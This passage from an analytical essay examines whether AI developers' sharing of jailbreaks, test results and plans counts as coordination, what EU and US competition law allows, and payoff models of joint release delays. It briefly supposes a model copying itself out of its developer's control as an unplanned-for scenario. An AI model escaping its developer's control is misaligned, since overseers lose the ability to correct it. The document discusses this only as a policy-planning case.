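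This last gap matters most for the argument from agreement. If members lose access when they stop contributing, their disclosures probably depend on one another. But the FMF says the agreement "enables" firms to share, and it may only give them permission and legal cover. In that case, A might have wanted to warn B all along, and the agreement only removed its lawyers' objections. A's warning would then be unilateral, even though it went through a shared channel.

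The evidence is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published the material in the early briefings, so they evidently didn't need a promise of anything in return. Reciprocal sharing is more plausible for repositories of working jailbreaks, which are valuable and awkward to publish. A developer might well refuse to give one to a competitor that never contributed.

### A notice that changes nothing

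Suppose developer A sends developer B a jailbreak through a reciprocal channel. B tries it on its own model, finds that it doesn't work, and does nothing more. This exchange can still meet all three conditions.

Both firms know about the jailbreak, so they have at least mutual knowledge.

B got little from this notice beyond some reassurance. But expected benefit is what counts, and both developers could reasonably expect to gain from belonging to the channel. Similarly, a driver can be glad to have insurance even in a year without an accident.

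The condition on changed actions is harder to meet. A's disclosure meets it if A would have kept quiet had it not expected similar disclosures from B. B may also have changed its behaviour. A confidential exchange presumably limits what members can do with what they receive, whereas B could have published a paper about the jailbreak if it had found it by itself. B may now keep quiet because it expects that A would otherwise stop sharing.

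So an exchange can be coordination even when nobody writes a patch. However, A and B have coordinated only on disclosure and secrecy, not on when to release their models or how much to spend on safety. When someone announces that developers are coordinating, it helps to ask what they are coordinating on.

An agreement also fails this test if its members would have sent the same notices and kept the same secrets without it. It would still be useful if it made the notices faster or safer to send.

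### Exchanging plans

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers should share their plans as well as facts about their models, because current safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and offer too little if prevention fails. In a crisis, developers, governments and cloud companies might be having crucial conversations for the first time, without knowing how the others make decisions.

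Mengesha's remedy is "note-exchange", in which these parties show one another their if-then plans before anything goes wrong. They would disclose both the events that trigger a response and the reasoning that leads from trigger to action. Developers already publish some triggers, such as the capability levels at which they require stronger safeguards. A competitor can learn from these when a developer will start to worry, but often not what that developer would do in an unfamiliar case. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. It isn't obvious how dangerous that would be, and current policies have no explicit response for it.

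To organise the exchange, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would maintain. It would work like this:

1. An independent panel with rotating members draws up a library of scenarios and the harm that each could cause.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file plans for these scenarios. Each plan sets out what would trigger a response, what the filer would do, and what resources it would commit. The plans have a standard format and a time stamp so that others can compare them.
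3. The registry reviews the plans together, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
4. The participants learn from drills and real incidents, and the panel updates the scenarios.

The scenarios could be widely available while the plans stayed restricted. Mengesha expects the filings to create common knowledge, but worries about cheap talk, meaning easy promises that the speaker is unlikely to keep. Filers with good plans might therefore get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger occurred and they didn't act.

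Filing a plan isn't enough to count as coordination on the strict view, since Humpage's governments also disclose their intentions without coordinating. The adjustment would come in step 3. Suppose A's plan for an escaped model relies on a cloud provider to shut down the affected servers within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. When the registry points this out, the provider agrees to act on a verified request from A, and A agrees to cover the provider's losses if the alarm is false. Each has changed its plan because of the other's, before any model has escaped.

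### Why plans come closer than facts

The difference between facts and plans is clearest in the middle range of Grace's model, where each player wants to do what the other does and so needs to know what the other will do. A plan changes a player's estimate of what the other will do, while a fact about the danger changes its estimate of p.

The same is true of the three-month delay in the running example. Learning of the deeper weakness isn't enough to make B wait alone. But suppose A tells B that it will wait three months if B does. If B believes this, both A and B have a reason to wait that they didn't have before.

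Sharing a fact can sometimes reveal what a developer plans to do. If developer A has publicly committed to pausing whenever a model fails a certain test, and has a good record of keeping its commitments, then developer B can infer from news of a failed test that A will pause. What matters is how much B can learn about A's future conduct, whether or not A describes it directly.

But sharing plans can also make restraint less likely. If A tells B that it will launch on schedule whatever happens, B has more reason to launch too. Mengesha points to a real plan that depends on competitors' conduct. Anthropic has noted that it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha considers this the right kind of mechanism because it is transparent and conditional, but observes that it relaxes a commitment. If two developers had such clauses,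 each might weaken its safeguards in response to the other, making everyone else less safe.

Mengesha also expects problems with the registry. Firms might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, or mistake a filed plan for adequate preparation, and companies or officials might influence the choice of scenarios to suit themselves. Mengesha answers that a flawed scheme now is better than a perfect one later, and that a small version would need only some scenarios, willing filers, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. That seems reasonable for emergency preparation, where even a working phone number is an improvement. It's less convincing for a costly delay, because a developer that trusts a competitor's empty promise could lose its customers to that competitor.

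### Does almost any contact count?

The main objection to the broad view is that it counts too much as coordination. Competing companies are in contact all the time. Their researchers meet at conferences, their lawyers write to one another, and their executives comment on one another's products. If all of this is coordination, learning that AI developers coordinate tells us almost nothing.

Malone and Crowston offer a partial answer. If activities don't depend on one another, there is nothing to coordinate. When someone at A congratulates someone at B on a new office, no activity at either firm depends on the message, so sending it isn't coordination. But this excludes very little between competitors, because A's prices affect B's sales and A's launch affects B's schedule. Malone and Crowston even say it can be useful to treat competition as a form of coordination. By that standard, A and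 B were coordinating before anyone found a jailbreak, because they were selling to the same customers.

Grace's sand example is broader still, because it doesn't require any contact. People who have never met avoid sand for the same reason. By the same logic, all developers are coordinating when each protects its own data centres from fire.

The objection largely doesn't apply to the argument from agreement, because that argument doesn't count every exchange as coordination. It excludes a paper that A would have published anyway, a warning that A would have sent without expecting anything back, and a leak. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer may choose to brief a government agency informally on early results from testing its own models for weaknesses. Such a briefing counts only if at least one side acts because of what it expects from the other, for instance if the developer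 speaks openly because the agency has promised to share intelligence about attackers.

Someone who prefers Malone and Crowston's definition can still avoid empty claims by naming the dependency and asking how well the parties manage it. In the jailbreak example, B's patch depends on A's discovery, and A can manage this well by telling B quickly. The three-month delay involves what Malone and Crowston call a simultaneity constraint, because it only works if both firms wait at the same time. To manage that, they would need to agree on when to start, how long to wait, and what to do if one of them launches early. The FMF has announced procedures for sharing jailbreaks, but none for agreeing on a delay.

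## The view from competition law: what is shared decides

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, is meant to keep rivals making their decisions separately. Much like someone with the strict view, a competition authority checks whether two AI developers have adjusted to each other, but it sees such adjustment as a problem. When developers exchange safety information, the authority mostly looks at how much each firm has learned about what the other will do in the market. Frontier developers sell in both the European Union and the United States, so they have to follow both sets of rules.

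### Concerted practices in the EU

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition. It also prohibits concerted practices, in which rivals, without a formal agreement, knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The EU's Court of Justice gave this definition in a 1972 case about dyes. ICI and other manufacturers had raised prices three times between 1964 and 1967, by similar percentages and at almost the same time. The Court ruled against ICI, holding that parallel prices don't prove a concerted practice by themselves but can be strong evidence of one if normal competition would not have produced them.

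In a 1975 case about sugar producers, the Court added that each firm must decide for itself how to act. A firm may adapt to what its competitors do and to what it expects them to do, but it may not tell a competitor what it is planning. Under this rule, B can study A's past launches to guess when the next one will come, but A can't tell B the date.

Two 1999 judgments about a cartel in polypropylene, a plastic, come close to the strict view. In *Anic* and *Hüls*, the Court said that a concerted practice requires contact between the firms, conduct on the market that follows the contact, and a causal link between the two. But if a firm takes part in the contact and stays in the market, the Court presumes that it takes account of what it learned from its rivals, especially if they meet regularly over a long period. The firm has to prove otherwise.

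The strict view's most serious difficulty is that outsiders can't observe what a firm would have done otherwise. The Court's presumption deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the firm, the only party likely to have the evidence. That seems reasonable for prices, since a manager who knows a rival's next price can hardly ignore it when setting their own.

In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court applied the presumption to a single meeting in June 2001, at which five Dutch mobile operators discussed cutting their payments to dealers. One conversation can be enough if the firms have only one decision to discuss. BIAC's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a paper by the group that represents business at the OECD, notes that the authority didn't have to show any effect on the market. The paper also cites *Banco BPN* (2024), a case about Portuguese banks, in which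 the Court confirmed that an exchange of sensitive information can be a restriction "by object" even if it isn't part of a wider cartel. A restriction by object is harmful enough by nature that an authority needn't prove its effects.

### The American requirement of an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A plaintiff has to show an agreement, which can be informal. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough. If A and B each get an email from an outside researcher and patch their models the same afternoon, they haven't agreed to anything.

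But firms can also agree only to exchange information. In *Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the price they had last charged or quoted to a particular customer, but they had not agreed on what to charge. Each firm answered because it expected the others to answer its own requests, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough to establish concerted action. The broad view's argument from agreement relies on essentially the same reasoning.

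In American law, though, a joint act can still be lawful. In *Gypsum* (1978), a case about plasterboard manufacturers who phoned one another to check prices, the Supreme Court said that exchanging price data can sometimes make a market more efficient. Courts therefore usually assess exchanges under the rule of reason, which means weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), for example, fourteen oil companies had shared detailed information about what they paid managers and technical staff, and a federal appeals court allowed an employee's lawsuit to go ahead. The court was concerned that the data was current and specific, that employees couldn't see it, and that the companies met to discuss it.

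Courts still disagree about how much evidence of an agreement they need. On July 29, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that used the same pricing software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court found an agreement plausible because the hotels allegedly supplied current, non-public data, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed the software's recommendations. Another appeals court had rejected a similar Las Vegas case in August 2025, though its allegations differed somewhat. The law firm Mayer Brown's review, *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), concludes that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information.

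The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also passes non-public information between competitors who know that the others contribute. The difference is in what they share. A hotel can use a rival's occupancy figures to set its room rates, but a jailbreak is of little use to a developer setting the price of a model.

### What makes an exchange risky

The secretariat of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains the economics behind these rules in its background note *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (May 2026). Firms that want to collude usually have to reach a common understanding, check that everyone is sticking to it, and punish anyone who isn't. The secretariat assesses an exchange of information by asking whether it makes any of these easier.

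The secretariat reports that several countries now treat information exchange as a possible offence in its own right, rather than only as evidence of a cartel. Others do not, and countries differ in how much proof they require. Officials have become less confident that old, aggregated or public data is harmless. An average can reveal what a particular rival is doing if the market has few firms.

Exchanges can also have benefits. The secretariat gives the example of banks, which can make the financial system more stable by sharing information about risks, because one bank's failure can hurt the others. Frontier developers could make a similar argument for sharing information about jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

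However, the secretariat thinks benefits are more likely when information also reaches people outside the group of competitors, such as customers and investors. This is awkward for safety, because developers can't safely publish a working jailbreak, but a private channel between six of the largest companies in an industry would normally make a competition authority suspicious.

### Three messages from A to B

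Suppose developer A sends developer B one of three messages: the signature of a jailbreak (a pattern B's filters can look for); the result of a dangerous-capability test on a model A hasn't released; or the date A plans to release that model.

| Message | What B learns about A's plans | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak signature | Almost nothing | Unlikely to be a concerted practice | May be part of an agreement to exchange, but very likely a lawful one |
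| Capability result | Possibly when A will launch, and how strong its product will be | Depends on what B can infer | Depends on whether the firms have an agreement, and on its benefits and harms |
| Release date | The plan itself | Probably a concerted practice, even if A sends it only once | Not an agreement if B did nothing to invite it, but evidence of one if B replies in kind |

**The jailbreak signature** is the easy case. It describes an attack rather than A's business, so B can't use it to predict A's prices or launches, and it doesn't help either firm monitor or punish the other. But A would reveal its business plans if it added that it will take the affected product off the market for two weeks while it works on a fix, so the people who write these messages need to know what to leave out.

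**The capability result** is harder to classify. Suppose A writes that its next model can break into a corporate network without human help. B needs to know this if its own model is likely to develop the same ability. But B also learns that the model exists, that it is good at programming, and that A has started testing it.

B may also be able to infer A's plans by reading a shared test result alongside A's published safety policy. If the policy then requires safeguards that take about three months to build, B knows that A's launch will be late. The Court of Justice expects competitors to remain uncertain about each other's plans of this kind. Perversely, the more reliably A keeps its safety commitments, the more its test results reveal about its launches, and the greater its legal risk in sharing them.

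A can reduce the risk by describing the hazard and the test without naming the model, its score or its place in the release schedule. It can also send the message only to B's safety staff, on the condition that they don't share it with the people who plan B's products. Anonymity would help less. If the FMF reported only that "one member" had found the capability, each of the other five companies that signed the 2025 agreement would know the finding came from one of five competitors, and could probably guess which.

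Sharing **the release date** privately is close to a textbook violation in the EU. One private message from A telling B that it will launch on March 14 can be enough, as one meeting was in *T-Mobile*. B can't defend itself by saying that it only listened. Under the Court's case law, it would normally have to object openly or report the message to the authorities. In the US, A's message isn't an agreement if B neither asked for it nor responds to it, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a separate statute against firms that invite rivals to collude. In both jurisdictions, A could announce the same date on its website with much less risk, because customers could then use the information too.

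Safety work can't always be separated so neatly. If A's model is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, A may want to let B's security team use it before the launch, so that B can repair its own systems. B will know that a launch is coming. A government agency or an independent evaluator could arrange the early access, but B's engineers could still infer that a launch was coming.

The release date is also where competition law differs most from the other two views. Suppose A sends the date unasked, B does nothing with it, and both launch when they had already planned to. A and B haven't coordinated on the strict view, because neither adjusted, or under the argument from agreement, because A's disclosure didn't depend on anything from B. An EU authority could still presume that B took the date into account.

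By contrast, a reciprocal exchange of information about jailbreaks is coordination under the argument from agreement, and an American court might well find an agreement too, but it would have little reason to object. Finding an agreement doesn't settle the case, because the court's purpose is to decide whether the agreement harms competition.

### What makes a pause work also proves an agreement

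A mutual delay, such as the three-month wait in the running example, goes well beyond exchanging information. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that an agreement to pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the one most likely to break antitrust law. A pause of this kind is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. US courts call this an output restriction and ordinarily treat it as illegal per se, meaning they condemn it without considering the firms' reasons.

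EU law is no more permissive. Article 101's examples of prohibited agreements include those that limit production or technical development. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to reduce excess capacity by paying some processors to leave the industry. It held that the plan restricted competition by object, even if the processors meant it to remedy a crisis in their industry.

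Felstead's main point is that developers can't easily design a pause that avoids this problem. He lists what would make a pause effective: commitment, a duty to notify the others, verification, and consequences for anyone who defects. These features also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. He quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A signed document containing all these terms would be useful evidence for a plaintiff.

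A pause overlaps with a cartel because both need a common understanding, monitoring and punishment. If the developers leave these out to satisfy their lawyers, the pause will be easier to defend in court but less likely to hold.

The risk varies across the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Felstead considers it low if each developer decides for itself to pause under public pressure, because there is no agreement, but he doubts such a pause would achieve much. A contract between the developers is the riskiest version. He finds it more defensible for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, although one firm's failed test would still reduce another firm's output. A statute requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds would largely remove the problem, because complying with it would not be a conspiracy.

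The per se rule may be less certain to apply than this suggests. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's 1984 *NCAA* judgment, about limits on televised college football, for the principle that output restrictions are ordinarily illegal per se. But the Court didn't apply the per se rule in that case. It reasoned that a sports league can't exist without some joint rules, so it heard the association's justifications before ruling against it. Developers would struggle to make the same argument, since frontier models exist without a joint limit. They might do better by pointing out that courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar kinds of agreement, such as a pause that depends on safety tests.

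### Safety as a defence

Even if a court agreed to hear the developers' reasons, it might refuse to count safety among them. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry couldn't escape that decision by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own case.

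Safety can still matter under the judgment. Developers can argue that exchanging safety information improves competition, because sharing jailbreaks gives customers better products or because a common severity scale helps buyers compare them. A pause is much harder to defend this way, because the usual case for it is that competition between developers is dangerous, which is very close to what the engineers said.

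Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind. The possible harms are catastrophic, and they would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause that depends on test results and has independent monitoring. But he doubts that a company's chief lawyer would want to test this in court. The company could spend years in litigation and have to pay three times the damages it caused. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials had decided not to.

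EU law has slightly more room for such arguments. Article 101 exempts agreements that bring technical or economic progress if they meet several conditions, including giving consumers a fair share of the benefit. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice also accepted a Dutch rule that prevented lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. But in 2023 the Court said that the *Wouters* defence isn't available for restrictions by object, and an agreement to stop developing products could easily be one.

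Judges have reasons for their suspicion. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep competing plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. They won by four votes, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against one of the companies. The safety concern, that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes, was not absurd, but the companies had packed the meeting to protect their sales.

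### From the 2014 statement to the waiver debate

US officials addressed the easiest kind of sharing in a joint statement on cybersecurity, which the Department of Justice and the FTC issued on April 10, 2014. According to an analysis on the legal website Mondaq, the agencies said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about threats, such as attack signatures and defensive measures, if they designed the exchange properly. They distinguished this from information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. For AI developers, a jailbreak signature fits well in the technical category, while a release date belongs with prices and strategic plans.

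The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted some sharing of this kind from antitrust law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that the Act's existing wording could cover some exchanges between AI developers, but would prefer an explicit exemption for them. Congress set the Act to expire, originally in September 2025, so its protection depends on renewal.

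Meanwhile, US agencies were withdrawing their more general guidance. The Department of Justice withdrew its "safe harbour" statements on information exchange in February 2023, according to BIAC. In December 2024, the Department and the FTC also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. The two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026, and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

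Felstead argues that this uncertainty discourages developers from working together on safety. The evidence is mixed. FMF members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, only three months after the guidelines were withdrawn, so the lack of guidance didn't prevent a narrow exchange. But when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models later that year, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that they may have feared how regulators would react to tests of unreleased models. They could equally have wanted to protect trade secrets.

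The debate intensified on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some of the coordination he wanted was legally difficult and would need government support. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

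Altman and Amodei may have had different conversations in mind. Developers can discuss test methods and safeguards without a waiver, as Altman implied, but they take a much larger risk if they discuss how fast each of them should go. Miller (2026), an antitrust lawyer, describes Amodei's waiver in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* as covering talks about joint limits on the pace of development. Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes much further than a narrow waiver for conversations.

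Past and present officials responded within about a week, and none of those whom Mondaq quotes supported an exemption:

- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, wrote on September 14 that existing laws already cover dangerous products, and that AI has no exemption from them.
- Ferguson said on September 15 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use the two together to keep smaller rivals out.
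- Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said in a podcast published on September 19 that AI firms don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security anyway.
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division, suggested that existing law was flexible enough and mentioned the 2014 statement. In remarks that Bloomberg reported by September 21, he offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern.

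Ferguson's position is more consistent than it may look, because the collaboration guidelines he had wanted to keep have a weaker effect than an exemption. An exemption stops everyone from suing, while guidelines only indicate to companies what the agencies themselves are likely to do, although a judge may find them persuasive.

The difference soon mattered, because the first lawsuit came from customers. On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to a longer version of the same news report (Huamani, 2026), they object only to an agreement to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself. They therefore rely on the strict view's comparison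 with what each firm would do alone.

The plaintiffs also cite a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July 2026. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global effort. A safety researcher would read this as a frank description of a collective action problem, but a plaintiff's lawyer can use it to argue that no company would have slowed down alone, so companies that slow down together have probably agreed to. Courts treat conduct against a firm's own interest as one sign of an agreement, as the Third Circuit did in the casino case. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed, and public support for an essay may not be enough.

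The case is still at an early stage. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported in October that SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on November 16 that the judge had refused to let it separate.

Commentators have mostly sided with the officials. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a November 17 panel of antitrust experts. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be enough. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department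 tells a company whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. One panellist cited *Professional Engineers* in objecting to any weighing of safety against competition, and warned that officials would then have to consider every other social goal someone thought important. The Chamber printed the answers without names and didn't say how many people had replied, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

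Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and describes steps Anthropic is taking alone in the meantime. Both approaches avoid most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a statute or acts alone hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. In June, Felstead had called legislation the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term.

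### Lawful and safe are separate questions

If a competition authority approves an exchange of jailbreaks, it has judged the exchange unlikely to harm competition. It hasn't checked whether the jailbreaks were serious, whether anyone patched them, or whether the patches worked. A channel could therefore be lawful even if developers shared nothing important through it.

An unlawful agreement can also be good or bad for safety. A verified pause might prevent a disaster and still break the law, but the agreement in the European Commission's 2021 decision on car emissions made products worse. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about a system for cleaning diesel exhaust. According to the Commission, they agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of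 €875 million, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. If AI developers agreed on a common safety standard and agreed not to exceed it, they would be doing much the same thing, and competition law would protect safety by prohibiting it.

The law also affects what outsiders can learn about coordination. A developer may want to present a delay as a sacrifice, but its lawyers will want it to say that it decided alone and for its own reasons, whether or not it was watching a competitor. They will also discourage employees from writing down that they expect a rival to wait, which is the evidence someone with the strict view would most want.

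## Whether shared knowledge gives developers a reason to act

A developer can lawfully receive a warning, understand it and believe it, and still have no good reason to change its plans. Two firms can share a warning and gain nothing from it, because each expects to lose if it alone holds back. Under the strict view, which requires that coordination leave everyone better off, such an exchange would not count as coordination.

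### A choice between delay and release

Suppose developers A and B each have a model ready, with a weakness that would take three months to fix. Let h be the harm a developer suffers from releasing its model without the fix, for instance through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. If both delay, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one releases, it wins most of the customers and gets 5 − h, while the other gets 0. If both release, they split the customers and spend heavily competing for them, so each gets 2 − h. These numbers are invented to illustrate when a warning would matter.

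| A's payoff, then B's | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 4, 4 | 0, 5 − h |
| A releases | 5 − h, 0 | 2 − h, 2 − h |

What each firm should do depends on h:

- If h is below 1, releasing pays whatever the other firm does, because 5 − h is more than 4 and 2 − h is more than 0. Both release, although both would be better off if both delayed.
- If h is between 1 and 2, delaying pays only if the other firm delays too.
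- If h is above 2, delaying pays whatever the other firm does. Each delays unprompted, which is what Keohane calls harmony, and they don't need to coordinate.

A warning is news that h is higher than the firms thought. If it raises their estimate from 0.2 to 0.8, they expect a release to hurt them four times as much, but they still release. If it raises their estimate to 2.5, both delay without any agreement. Grace's race model has the same three ranges, but in that model a disaster hits both players, not only the one that built.

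The middle range needs a little more arithmetic. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will delay. A expects 4p from delaying. From releasing, it expects p(5 − h) + (1 − p)(2 − h), which simplifies to 2 − h + 3p. So A should delay if

p > 2 − h.

A has to be more than 90% sure that B will delay if h is 1.1, but only more than 10% sure if h is 1.9. A warning can therefore help even if it doesn't settle whether to delay, because it lowers the confidence each firm needs. But A also has to consider whether B has had the same warning and what B expects A to do, so the outcome may depend on whether the warning is common knowledge.

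### Who gains from a warning

Suppose h is 2.5, but only A knows this, and B thinks it is 0.5. B releases, expecting at least 1.5. A delays, because releasing as well would give it −0.5, so A gets 0 and B gets 2.5. If A warns B and B believes the warning, both delay and get 4 each, so A gains 4 and B gains 1.5.

A would therefore send this warning even if it expected nothing in return and cared nothing about B. Telling B that its product isn't ready may slow it down, whereas each disclosure in the exchange of jailbreaks hurt the sender and helped a competitor fix its product.

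If the harm h is 1.5, both firms get 0.5 when both release. Each gains another 3.5 from the warning if both then delay, and nothing if they don't. If h is 0.8, both release with or without the warning, and neither gains from it. So whether a shared warning about the same weakness can benefit both firms depends on how large the harm is.

A also has a reason to exaggerate, because it gains if B slows down. Suppose h is really 0.5 and A claims that it is 2.5. If B believes this and delays, A can release alone and get 4.5 instead of 1.5, while B gets 0. Alaga and Schuett raise a similar concern about dishonest calls for a pause. B should be wary of any warning that would keep it out of the market unless it can check the claim itself. B can check a reported jailbreak by trying the prompt on its own model, but a claim that the next generation of models will be dangerous would be much harder to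 check.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

So far h has included only the harm to the firm that releases the system. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who neither built nor bought it. A biased tool for deciding which defendants to hold before trial is more likely to hurt defendants than the institutions that buy it, and future generations harmed by an AI system can't punish the company responsible at all.

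Suppose a release does 16 units of harm in total and the firm suffers a twentieth of it. Then h is 0.8, and both firms release. Each ends up with 1.2, while outsiders suffer about 30 units of harm from the two releases. New evidence that each release does 30 units of harm would raise h to 1.5, and the firms might then delay if they trusted each other. Neither firm would delay unprompted unless the total harm per release exceeded 40 units.

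Worse evidence may not raise h, because a company can't lose more than it has. Askell and colleagues observe that this limit may lead companies to give too little weight to catastrophes. If A goes bankrupt at h = 1.8, it has no financial reason to delay unprompted, however bad the evidence gets.

A company can have other reasons to act. A large enough disaster would also harm its staff and customers. Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, but assume it to model a worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Liability law and regulation can also make the company bear more of the harm. If the firm in the example had to compensate outsiders for half of the 16 units, h would be at least 8, and the warning that had changed nothing before would give the firm more than enough reason to act.

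"Common benefit" is therefore ambiguous. If it means a benefit to the developers, a joint delay can qualify even when the product is harmless (h = 0). Both firms still prefer it, because avoiding an expensive fight for customers gives them 4 each instead of 2. The customers wait longer and gain nothing. This is an ordinary cartel, and the subscribers suing OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google say roughly the same thing has happened to them.

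Askell and colleagues make the same point with a price war. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies, but their customers pay less because the companies don't solve it. A race to release unsafe AI differs because people outside the companies also lose. Even so, developers can gain from holding back together without the public gaining too. The public benefits only if the harm avoided outweighs what customers went without.

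### Five factors, and which of them information can move

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, looked for changes that would make developers more likely to cooperate. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development while continuing to compete. A developer should cooperate if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where p is its confidence that the other developer will cooperate. It gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it takes advantage of the other's cooperation, and d if neither cooperates. The rule p > 2 − h comes from putting the example's payoffs into this formula.

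They identify five factors, one for each letter. The last column applies them to safety information.

| Factor | What makes a developer more likely to delay | In the example | Can information move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the other will delay | p | Yes, if it concerns the other's plans or record |
| Shared upside | A higher payoff if both delay | 4 | Partly, for instance through evidence that a fix will work |
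| Low exposure | A smaller loss from delaying alone | 0 | Rarely, unless it reaches customers or regulators |
| Low advantage | A smaller gain from releasing alone | 5 − h | Yes, a credible warning lowers it |
| Shared downside | A worse payoff if both release | 2 − h | Yes, a credible warning lowers it |

Askell and colleagues write that these factors can be moved by changing the world, for example by rewarding responsible development, or by giving a developer evidence about the world as it is. A warning can only provide evidence. It helps most if developers are racing because they have underestimated the danger. A careless developer that thinks the danger is low will release, and a cautious competitor that expects this may release too. If the careless developer learns the truth, the cautious one no longer has to fear being the only one to delay.

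A warning has the least effect on exposure. If A delays alone, it loses its customers to B even if both know exactly how dangerous B's product is. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research, gives an example from electronics of low exposure. The EU requires manufacturers to use lead-free solder in products sold there, so a manufacturer that complies has little to fear from one that doesn't. Knowing that lead is poisonous wouldn't have protected the complying manufacturer in the same way.

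Developers that can be harmed by each other's releases have a reason to want each other to be careful, but that harm gives them no reason to be careful themselves. Suppose B's release lowers A's payoff by 1 whatever A does. If B releases, A gets −1 by delaying and 1 − h by releasing, so releasing is still better by 2 − h. Similarly, an accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them, which may help explain why nuclear companies wanted someone to inspect one another's plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry.

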